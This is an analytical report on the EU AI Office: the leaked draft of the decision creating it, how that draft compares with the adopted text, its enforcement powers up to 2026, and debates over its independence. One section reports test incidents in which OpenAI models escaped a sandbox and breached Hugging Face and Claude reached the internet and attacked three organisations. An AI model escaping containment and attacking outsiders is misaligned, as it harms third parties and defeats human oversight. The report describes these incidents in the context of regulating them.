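# The leaked draft of the European Commission decision creating the EU AI Office, January 2024

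## What was leaked, and how the AI Office came to be proposed

On 23 January 2024, Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, reported on a leaked draft of a European Commission decision to set up a European Artificial Intelligence Office (*EU Commission readies establishment of AI Office*, 2024). The office, usually called the AI Office, was to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. Negotiators had settled the substance of that law in December 2023, but it was not yet in force. Euractiv expected the Commission to adopt the decision the next day and bring it into force on 21 February.

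The Commission kept to both dates. On 24 January the Commissioners, acting together as the College, approved the decision as part of a package of measures for start-ups and smaller companies, as Eunews (2024) reported that day. Thierry Breton, then the Commissioner for the internal market, signed it. The EU's Official Journal published the text on 14 February, and the office legally came into existence a week later.

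The AI Act took much longer. Member states gave it their final approval on 21 May, according to Digital Watch's *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act*, and Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* dates its entry into force to 1 August 2024. The EU therefore had an office to enforce the Act more than five months before the Act entered into force. In the preamble to the adopted decision, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Commission explained that it wanted preparations to start "as a matter of urgency", and it kept open the option of revising the decision once the Act was law.

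### A decision the Commission could take alone

An EU regulation such as the AI Act needs the agreement of both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. The Commission could adopt the decision that leaked in January 2024 on its own, because it belongs to a class of acts by which the Commission organises its own departments. Such an act puts no duties on AI companies. Those duties, and the fines for breaching them, come from the AI Act, which the adopted decision calls "the forthcoming Regulation" throughout because the law was not yet finished.

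The Commission placed the new office in DG CONNECT (also written DG CNECT), its directorate-general, or department, for communications networks, content and technology. DG CONNECT officials had already presented the AI Act's enforcement chapters to national governments. The AI Office is part of the department's administrative structure under Article 1 of the adopted decision, and it works within the department's annual management plan under the preamble. The Commission added a footnote to make clear that the AI Office is not a "European office" as defined in EU budget law, which is a distinct kind of administrative body such as the anti-fraud office OLAF.

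Much of the office's intended work concerned general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products built by other firms. An employer's software for sorting job applications is an AI system with one purpose, but the language model underneath it may also run a tutoring service and a search engine. A flaw in the model can turn up in products whose makers never saw how it was trained.

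In the Act, "systemic risk" means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model. *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission's statement after the December 2023 deal, describes transparency rules for all general-purpose models and further binding duties for very powerful models that could pose systemic risks. Developers of those models must also manage the risks, monitor serious incidents, evaluate the model and test it adversarially, that is, by trying to make it fail.

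### From a coordinating board to an office

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 did not include an AI Office. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe, would have supervised the rules with help from a European Artificial Intelligence Board. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a slide presentation by a DG CONNECT official to national delegations, gave the national level the "key role for implementation". The Board would coordinate. The Commission would chair it, prepare its meetings and serve as its secretariat, and the Board would need the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure.

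The idea of an office came from Parliament. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members steering the bill, circulated amendments that replaced the Board with a central body, which a Euractiv article reposted by PYMNTS described as a little short of a new EU agency. At that stage they were mainly concerned with cross-border cases. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them had jurisdiction, the office would have had three months to issue a binding decision. There seemed to be broad agreement that enforcement needed some central element, but conservative members had previously resisted a full agency because of its cost.

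Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (K&L Gates, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate On European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Amendments 523 to 549 deal with the office and rewrite Articles 56 to 58 of the Commission's proposal. The official publication, European Parliament (2024), did not appear until 23 January 2024, coincidentally the day Euractiv described an office very different from Parliament's.

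Under the amendments, the AI Office "shall be an independent body of the Union" and "shall have legal personality". Legal personality would have let it hold rights and obligations in its own name, which a part of a Commission department cannot do. It was to have its seat in Brussels and adequate money and staff.

A management board would have run it. Each member state's supervisory authority would have sent one representative with one vote. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Fundamental Rights Agency would each have had a non-voting seat. The board would have taken the strategic decisions, adopted the budget, and appointed or removed an executive director. It would also have elected a chair from among its voting members, for a four-year term renewable once. This would have excluded the Commission, which was to be the chair under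 the 2021 design.

Under the European Parliament's proposal, the office would have been accountable to Parliament and the Council. Its executive director would have answered to the management board and attended hearings when either institution asked. The director was to neither "seek nor take instructions from any government or from any other body". EU rules on public access to documents would have applied to the office's files.

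Parliament gave this independent body little power to compel anyone. Early amendments would have let it make binding decisions, but by the June vote that power had been reduced to a role as "mediator" between authorities. Most of its remaining tasks were advice, coordination, opinions and monitoring, including a regular dialogue with developers of foundation models, a term that overlaps heavily with the later "general-purpose AI models". Comparisons between Parliament's office and the one the Commission created tend to focus on the loss of independence, but they should also consider how little Parliament's office could have done on its own authority.

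The Council of the European Union came to the idea by another route. In a negotiating note of 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish presidency told the other governments that rules on general-purpose models would need more centralised oversight than national market surveillance could offer. It proposed an AI Office with powers to enforce those rules, and left the supervision of ordinary AI systems to the national authorities. The Board would remain, now chaired by a member state's representative. The presidency wanted the Commission to host the office, arguing that this "would ensure the most effective use of resources".

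The note also shows that the January decision was planned in advance. Its draft articles already refer to an office set up "by Commission decision", with a blank for the date, and preserve the Commission's "powers of organisation". Ten days before the political deal, the presidency was therefore assuming that the Commission would create the office itself and that the AI Act would only refer to it.

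Parliament's negotiators accepted the location during the final talks. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* described a provisional compromise, reached in a first session of 22 hours on 6 and 7 December, that placed the office under the Commission and said it could have its own budget line. The same session produced the provisional agreement on foundation models, for which France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Agence Europe also reported that national authorities would make up the office. They did not, and Agence Europe may have confused the office with the Board. The overall deal followed on 8 December, and the Commission announced that an office within the Commission would supervise the new rules on general-purpose models.

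Euractiv later wrote that the negotiators had "downsized" Parliament's idea. That is plainly right about the office's legal standing, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, calls the result a "quasi-agency". The word describes the office's reach less well, because the office became part of the Commission, the only institution that would hold enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Parliament gave up a separate body with mostly advisory functions and got a Commission unit with a part in enforcement. Whether that was a good outcome for Parliament depends on how freely the unit can act, which was still a sensitive question inside the Commission when the draft leaked.

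The legislators never wrote the office's founding terms into the Act. In the version that member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, reproduced as the EU AI Act's *Article 55b* (2024), the Commission "has established" the office by a decision whose number is still blank. The final law identifies the decision by its date, 24 January 2024, and defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so references to the office in the Act mean the Commission. The short administrative draft deserved attention because it set out the office's structure, place in the hierarchy and sources of money, and neither Parliament nor the Council would vote on it.

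### What survives of the draft

The leaked file does not appear to be public. The opening paragraphs of Euractiv's article are still available in a repost by Design & Reuse, a catalogue for chip designers, and two summaries cover more of the article. The more useful one is *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, from Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. The other, a post on a site of the Italian university LUMSA, credits the story to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi. Neither summary shows a date, but both describe the decision's adoption as still to come.

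The leaked document was probably genuine and close to final, because the adopted decision matches Euractiv's report on the date of entry into force, the appeal to urgency and the expected day of adoption. Euractiv gave the February date "according to the document", but used the weaker phrase "Euractiv understands" for its claim that officials amended the draft after an internal consultation, the round in which other Commission departments comment on a text. The adopted decision does contain wording that protects the other departments' responsibilities, but Euractiv is the only source for the claim that this wording was added late, since no earlier version is available for comparison.

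The summaries need more caution because they mix the draft's contents with background from Euractiv's article and their own interpretations. For example, Digital Watch lists a separate budget line among the draft's provisions, but Euractiv describes it as a result of the negotiations over the AI Act. The adopted decision contains no such line, and in the European Commission's *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024), slides shown to national delegations on 30 January, officials traced it to a joint statement by Parliament and the Council. Digital Watch almost certainly attributed it to the wrong document. LUMSA also wrote that the budget line ensured "a degree of operational autonomy", a claim found neither in Euractiv's opening paragraphs nor in the decision.

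Other passages are evidently background. Both summaries mention OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which are unlikely to appear in a Commission decision on administrative structure and do not appear in the adopted text. Digital Watch's account of the office's tasks is harder to classify because it appears under the heading "Why does it matter?" and mixes the draft's provisions with an explanation of the AI Act.

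The adopted decision offers a partial check on the summaries. Digital Watch describes a forum with the open-source community to develop best practices for safe development and use, in nearly the words of the adopted Article 4. The article it summarises was written before adoption, so that phrasing could only have come from the draft, and the provision was very probably there on 23 January. Where a summary includes something that the adopted decision lacks, the Commission may have deleted it just before adoption, or the summary may have taken it from the background in Euractiv's article. Omission from the summaries is even weaker evidence about the draft, because they condense a news article that was itself selective.

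## The tasks and powers in the draft and in the adopted decision

Nearly all the tasks in reports of the leaked draft are also in the adopted decision, often in the same order. The Commission set them out in Articles 2 to 7. Article 3, the longest, covers putting the AI Act into practice. Article 2(2) adds tasks that have little to do with enforcement, such as promoting AI in the European economy.

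The comparison can also use a third summary of Euractiv's article, the undated blog post *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI*. It is fuller than the summaries by Digital Watch and LUMSA, but it reads like a machine translation (it calls the AI Board the "IA Board of Directors"), so its exact wording is weak evidence. It also describes a communication that the Commission had already adopted, so it was not based on Euractiv's article alone.

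### What the office was to do

Article 3 begins with the office's tasks on general-purpose AI models. The office develops tools, methods and benchmarks for measuring what these models can do, monitors how developers apply the rules, and watches for unforeseen risks. It also responds to alerts from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise it. Digital Watch and the blog post both report these tasks. Like the adopted text, the blog post also specifically mentions cases where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

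Under Article 3(1)(d), the office investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models by collecting complaints and alerts, conducting evaluations and helping to prepare Commission decisions. The summaries of the draft describe somewhat stronger investigative tools.

For most other AI systems, national authorities enforce the AI Act and the office supports them. It helps them exchange information, collects notifications, sets up databases, and gives technical support for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. It also coordinates enforcement of the AI Act with that of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms that the Commission enforces itself. The summaries give social media recommender systems and search rankings as examples, but neither is in the adopted text, and both are probably the journalist's.

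Article 3(2) lists most of the preparatory work. Three of its nine tasks begin with "assisting the Commission in the preparation" and cover Commission decisions, guidelines, requests for technical standards, and the implementing and delegated acts by which the Commission fills in the details of a law. The blog post covers secondary legislation, uniform application, guidance, standardisation requests and sandboxes in the same order as points (a) to (e), which is good evidence that the draft already contained this list in nearly its final form. The post also mentions codes of practice, the secretariat of the AI Board, and administrative support for the scientific panel and the advisory forum, all of which the Commission kept.

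The office's remaining tasks involve working with others. Under Article 4, it consults scientists, civil society and the open-source community. Under Article 5, it works with other Commission departments, notably the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, on testing models. Under Article 7, it takes part in international cooperation. All three tasks appear in some form in the summaries.

Under Article 2(2)(c), the office is to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and work with start-ups. The draft evidently included this too, since both Digital Watch and the blog post mention innovation ecosystems and cooperation with public and private actors. The office was therefore to both encourage the industry and police part of it, which drew objections.

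### Three possible differences

The summaries contain three items that are not in the adopted decision.

| Item | Summaries of the draft | Adopted decision | Is a change proven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative tools | The office requests documents and mitigation measures | Article 3(1)(d) has "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission" | No. Possibly the reporter's gloss |
| GenAI4EU | The office monitors this initiative's progress | Does not name it | No. Possibly from another leaked paper |
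| European Data Protection Supervisor | One summary names it as a body to cooperate with | Does not name it | No. Possibly an added example |

The investigative tools matter most. Digital Watch and the blog post both list document requests, evaluations and requests for mitigation measures, so the list was almost certainly in Euractiv's article. Neither mentions helping to prepare Commission decisions. In the Official Journal, Article 3(1)(d) ends with a stray full stop before its semicolon. Late editing often leaves such slips, though they have other causes too.

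Other evidence suggests that the reported list was the journalist's gloss on the draft. Euractiv understood that the leaked version already included changes from the internal consultation, so if the list had been in the draft, the Commission would have had to rewrite a central clause very shortly before adoption. The phrase about preparing decisions is also standard wording in this text and appears again in Article 3(2)(a). The strongest evidence is that the reported list closely follows the AI Act. According to *Recital 164* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, the office should be able to investigate "by requesting documentation and information, by conducting evaluations" and by requesting measures from developers. A journalist who knew the Act could easily have used these powers to explain the draft's short clause.

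The law firm Baker McKenzie's note on the adopted decision also lists document requests and measures to mitigate violations, although the decision contains neither. The note's wording is so close to the summaries of Euractiv's article that it cannot count as independent evidence about the draft. But it does show how easily a description of the decision can include powers from elsewhere. It seems more likely that these powers were added in describing the draft than that the draft contained them, although only the leaked file could settle the question.

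GenAI4EU was a Commission initiative to promote generative AI in strategic sectors. All three summaries mention it, so it was probably in Euractiv's article. The blog post introduces it with "As revealed by Euractiv", which is odd in a text that relies on Euractiv throughout. The phrase would make sense if the original article was citing an earlier Euractiv story about a different document, which may have been a paper from the start-up package that the Commission adopted along with the decision. The omission had no visible effect. When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, in a text reposted by the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY, it gave one unit the job of coordinating GenAI4EU.

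Only the blog post names the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The adopted decision requires cooperation with "all relevant bodies, offices and agencies of the Union" and gives only one example, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. The blog post's writer may have added the Supervisor as an obvious example, because under the AI Act it oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use. Even if the Commission did delete the name, the general duty still covers the Supervisor.

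### From an alert to a binding decision

If the scientific panel suspected that a model already on sale in Europe could break into computer networks without human help, how much would the wording of the investigation clause matter to the developer?

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and the reasons for it. The Commission, acting through the office and after informing the AI Board, may then use its powers to investigate, but the alert does not oblige it to.

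It would probably begin with a request for documents. Under Article 91 the Commission may request the developer's technical documentation and other information, and the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If testing is needed, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the Board. The Commission formally requests access to the model and may appoint independent experts to evaluate it on its behalf. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires an access request to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing.

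If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures under Article 93. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers adequate commitments during another structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, but only after sending it preliminary findings and giving it a chance to reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

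In this example the office receives the alert, talks to the company, runs the tests and drafts the papers, while the Commission makes the formal requests and binding decisions. "Assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission" therefore accurately describes the office's part in the later stages. If the leaked draft had the office requesting documents and mitigation measures, it described the same procedure but was less precise about who formally acts.

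The developer's legal position would have been the same under either wording, because references to the AI Office in the Act mean the Commission (Article 3(47)). Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the office. An internal decision could not add to those powers. The Commission acknowledged this in Article 3(1) of the decision, which describes these tasks as "stemming from the forthcoming Regulation".

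The wording could still have mattered inside the Commission. A clause that let the office send document requests might have strengthened the case for letting its head sign them without approval from higher up. That would have given the office more autonomy without changing what a company had to hand over.

### The powers since August 2026

When the draft leaked, nobody could use these powers yet. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the four main powers as requesting information, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The Commission also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers.

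The transparency rules require providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

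The maximum fine for breaching these rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) also reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with €100 million up to €15 million. The 7% maximum given in some press reports comes from Article 99 and applies to prohibited practices, such as certain forms of manipulation and social scoring.

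The Commission has since added procedural rules. An implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers access to models, the selection of independent experts and the steps that lead to a fine. Under the consultation draft of that regulation, as described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission could issue a decision requiring access to source code, to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to every level of access the developer's own employees have. It could also tell the company to switch off logging that might reveal what the evaluators were doing. In urgent cases it could keep a model off the market on a first finding of a breach, and companies would have at least 14 days to answer preliminary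 findings. Using such access takes specialists, and the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

#### The 2026 amendment

The legislators had meanwhile expanded the office's powers. Under the original Act, the office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model (recital 161, reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes that competence exclusive and extends it to cases where the two developers belong to the same corporate group, so a group can no longer avoid the office's supervision by placing its chatbot in a sister company. The office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms and search engines. These provisions have applied since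 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

As an exception, national authorities continue to supervise some systems built on the same group's models. These are systems related to products under EU safety legislation, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. National authorities also continue to supervise outside companies that only use someone else's system. If a national authority suspects a breach in an area the office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

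The office has powers over the systems it supervises that Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for models. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that resists can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Under the final text, the office "may" start an investigation, whereas an earlier compromise in the Council would have obliged it to open proceedings whenever it had reasonable suspicion, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

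Through Article 75c, the amendment also applies the scale of fines in Article 99 to the systems the office supervises, including the 7% tier for prohibited practices. A company such as OpenAI could thus face a fine of up to 3% as the developer of a model and up to 7% if its chatbot engaged in a prohibited practice.

Under the new Article 75c, "the AI Office" finds a company in breach and imposes the fine, whereas the Commission's decision of January 2024 mentioned only assisting with decisions. Commission officials explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for national delegations, that the office would remain part of the Commission. Its decisions on AI systems are therefore still the Commission's.

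#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of the powers over models followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Gao, Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. There is no report that an alert from the scientific panel prompted the inquiries.

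The AI Office then sent the companies requests for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that "our AI Office" had sent them. In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had sent them. Both descriptions are correct, which suggests that the difference between the draft's reported wording and the adopted clause may have mattered little.

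Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources countered that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks stronger for a model that was already on sale when it escaped. For an unreleased model,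 the Commission would have to show that a developer's duties begin before the model reaches the market, and the Court of Justice might well make the final decision on that.

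## How independent the office would be

Just before adopting the decision, the Commission had apparently not settled whether the office would be a body with its own political aims or simply an extension of the unit that already handled the AI Act. Euractiv reported that the office's autonomy was still a sensitive matter inside the Commission.

The difference would matter most when enforcement became politically awkward. An office with its own aims might press for a fine even if trade or industry officials wanted to avoid one. An extended unit would send its proposal up the usual chain to a director-general, a Commissioner and finally the College, and could do little if someone along the way held it back.

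### The wording on other departments

The one detail Euractiv gave of the dispute is that officials added wording to the draft after the internal consultation, to make clear that the office should not interfere with the competences of Commission departments. Euractiv was describing the document it had obtained, so the leaked version probably already contained this wording. The known change was therefore made to an earlier draft, and there is no sign that the Commission reduced the office's autonomy further in the last hours before adoption.

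The matching passage in the European Commission's adopted decision is recital 7, which says the office's creation is "without prejudice to the functions of other Commission departments in their respective areas". The recital similarly protects the EU's diplomatic service in foreign and security policy, and the national authorities and EU agencies that supervise AI systems. It also says the office should not duplicate the work of other EU bodies when it issues guidance.

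A recital, which is part of a legal act's preamble, helps readers interpret the articles but creates no duties by itself. The decision's articles only require the office to work with other departments. A department that thought the office was intruding on its responsibilities could cite recital 7, but the decision has no procedure for settling the dispute.

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a healthcare AI system that processes sensitive patient data. The AI Office might stress the system's potential medical benefits, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, might insist on strict data protection. The paper suggests joint working groups or written agreements between the bodies, like the one between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

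The AI Office's independence depends more on its place in the Commission's hierarchy than on the non-interference wording, which limits the areas the office covers rather than how freely it can act within them. A competition authority, for example, can decide its own cases freely even though it has no say over tax policy.

### Four controls in the adopted text

The office is part of DG CONNECT and works under its annual management plan, which sets out the department's objectives and planned work for the year. Novelli and colleagues point out that the plan will guide both the office's priorities and its share of resources. DG CONNECT can therefore influence how much attention a subject gets without intervening in a particular case.

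Recital 7 adds that the office operates under the Commission's internal processes, which cover matters such as who signs a letter, which departments must comment on a proposal, and when a decision has to go to the College. The footnote to this mention of internal processes denies the office the status of a "European office". Under the EU's Financial Regulation, a European office has its own budget line in the Commission's section of the EU budget, and its director receives delegated authority to spend the money. The footnote rules out that arrangement for the AI Office.

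Almost every point differs from the body that Parliament had proposed in June 2023.

| | Parliament's proposal | Adopted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent EU body with legal personality | Part of DG CONNECT |
| Who sets priorities | Management board, with one vote for each member state | DG CONNECT, through its annual management plan |
| The Commission's role | Non-voting seat on the board | Runs the office |
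| Head | Executive director chosen by the board and barred from taking instructions | Not mentioned |
| Accountability | To Parliament and the Council, with hearings on request | No separate arrangement |
| Enforcement role | Mostly advice, monitoring and mediation | Investigates and helps prepare binding Commission decisions |

The word "independent" does not appear in the adopted decision. The most important omission is probably the ban on taking instructions, because it could have been kept when the office moved into the Commission. The anti-fraud office OLAF is administratively part of the Commission, but EU law forbids its director-general to take instructions on investigations from any government or institution, including the Commission. The legislators could have put a similar guarantee for the AI Office in the AI Act.

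Parliament's model would have made the office more independent of the Commission but not of national governments, because national authorities would have held all the votes on the board. France and Germany, for example, argued in early 2024 for looser rules on the most powerful models to shield their national champions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

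Governments also saw the structure that the Commission chose as a chance to influence the office. When ambassadors endorsed the AI Act on 2 February 2024, nine days after the Commission adopted its decision, France offered to host the office. The French economy and finance ministry told Agence Europe that it meant to be "very closely involved" in the office's work wherever that took place, because the office was "a service and not an agency". An agency's founding law and board would have defined how governments could take part, whereas much of their influence on a Commission department is informal and harder for outsiders to see.

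### Choosing the head

Most public criticism of the office's independence came after the Commission adopted the decision, so it was about the final version and how the Commission carried it out. The first major dispute was over who would head the office.

In March 2024 a Commission spokesperson said that the selection of the office's head would follow ordinary Commission procedures and begin only once the AI Act had final approval (Kroet, 2024, *Commission to look for head of AI Office*). Until then, two existing DG CONNECT units would do the office's work "with their current hierarchies", so the office was at first an extension of those units.

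On 11 April three members of Parliament from different political groups put a priority question to the Commission, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024). They wanted the director to be an internationally recognised expert who understood both the technology and its governance, and who would "stand strong in the face of unprecedented lobbying efforts". They asked how the Commission would select and attract such a person, and whether candidates would appear at public hearings in Parliament.

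A hearing would have restored a little of the accountability in Parliament's 2023 proposal. Candidates would have had to say in public how they would deal with the companies under their supervision, though MEPs would not have had a veto. The Commission appoints its own managers, so it had no legal obligation to agree to a hearing.

*Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (Kroet, 2024) reported that two names were circulating in May to head the office: Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* says three members of Parliament, probably the same three, were dissatisfied with the transparency of the process.

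The Commission chose Sioli about seven weeks after the question, shortly before the European elections. There is no report of a public hearing. Kilian Gross, who had presented the original AI Act proposal to national governments in 2021, took over the regulatory unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Both knew the law and the institution very well, which was useful because the first deadlines were months away. But neither was the outside figure the three members seem to have had in mind, and their appointment left open how the head would resist pressure from above.

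The Commission converted DG CONNECT's existing Directorate A into the AI Office, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported on 30 May. This largely answered the question that Euractiv had raised in January. Within the next few weeks, CAIDP Europe, the European branch of an AI policy research and advocacy group, compared the old and new structures. Its *EU AI Office* (2024) calls the new structure a "slight adaptation" of the old directorate. The group welcomed the office but regretted the "opacity" surrounding its creation, and wanted to know what part the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights, would play.

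### Lobbying and the code of practice

In July the debate over the office's independence shifted from its leadership to its dealings with companies. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, and a code of practice was to spell out how developers could meet them. Whoever drafted the code would therefore have considerable influence over what the law required in practice.

Benifei and other members of Parliament wrote to the office after learning that the Commission intended to involve only model providers at first. They feared that this would let the companies "define concrete practices on their own terms", according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They asked the office to include civil society, academics and a wider range of businesses. The Commission later opened the drafting to these groups.

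The January 2024 decision had left room for the approach the members objected to. Under Article 4, the office sets up forums where AI providers "contribute to the development of codes of conduct and codes of practice". A separate point covers regular consultations with scientists, civil society and citizens "to collect input". The office could give both groups equal weight, but the text describes a more direct role for the companies. A regulator needs the companies' technical knowledge, but it is hard to get it without letting them set the standard it will later judge them by.

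### Unclear autonomy and the "quasi-agency"

Novelli and colleagues published the most detailed legal criticism in September 2024. They found that neither the AI Act nor the Commission's decision specified the office's composition, how it would work with the rest of DG CONNECT, or how much operational autonomy it would have. They compared three possible designs: a central one inside the Commission, a separate EU agency, and a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies at arm's length. The Commission had chosen the central design, but Novelli and colleagues favoured the hybrid as the most robust.

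Novelli and colleagues were also concerned about how outsiders could hold the office to account. The office advised the Commission and issued no binding decisions of its own, at least before the 2026 amendment. Companies and others can challenge the Commission's binding acts in court, but they need to know how the Commission reached its decisions. If the decisive analysis came from the AI Office and passed through DG CONNECT, a challenger might see only the final reasoning. Novelli and colleagues therefore stressed the need to document and disclose the office's contributions, for example in the explanatory memoranda that accompany new rules.

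This is a serious objection, although it applies to much of the Commission's work. A company facing a fine is better placed because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings. The objection applies more strongly to guidance and secondary legislation, where a civil society group may never learn which outside experts influenced the text.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. It accepts that the office is not legally independent, but infers from its broad tasks that it has some discretion in practice, and calls it a "quasi-agency" because of this mismatch. The term is partly apt, because the people who choose the benchmarks, read the documentation and test the models will often know more about a case than their superiors, who may have little reason to overrule them. But this autonomy lasts only as long as the superiors allow it, and it is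 likely to be weakest when the political stakes are highest.

### Promoting AI and policing its makers

The office's task of promoting AI can conflict with its task of investigating developers. The adopted decision does not rank the two or require separate staff for them.

Staff who have been helping a European start-up find partners may be reluctant to see the project fail if the office receives a complaint that the start-up's model breaches the Act. They could have the opposite bias towards a large American developer, since strict enforcement might seem to help European rivals. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, warns of both biases. The Act's concept of systemic risk is still vague in practice, and the Commission could use that vagueness for political ends.

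Combining regulation and innovation policy also has advantages. Engineers who follow the technology for innovation policy can help inspectors understand it, and contact with small companies can show where a rule is unworkable. The Commission placed regulation and innovation in different units, which gives some separation in daily work. But both units report to the same head, whose previous job covered both AI and digital industry, so the head still faces the conflict between the two roles.

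None of the critics has shown that the promotional task has softened a particular enforcement decision. Such evidence would be hard to find, because the most likely sign of bias is an investigation that never opens. Bruegel likewise argues that inaction can distort the Commission's digital enforcement in general, but that outsiders rarely have the information to prove it.

### The Commission's reply

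National governments raised the issue again when the Commission proposed to give the office more power over AI systems. They asked whether it would be independent enough for the new role and whether it might become an agency. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), slides that officials presented to national delegations on 15 December, answers that the new enforcement powers "do not require transition into an agency" and that the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws.

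The officials also made a narrower legal argument, that the AI Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and so was "not subject to the same independence requirements" that the AI Act sets for national authorities. This reading of the law is defensible, since the Act sets those requirements for bodies that member states designate, and the legislators themselves gave the Commission its role.

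The reply shows that the arrangement is lawful and has precedents, but not why the same powers should need less protection from politics in Brussels than in a national capital. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) calls it ironic that the EU requires national regulators to be independent but has no equivalent rule for the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates with foreign governments.

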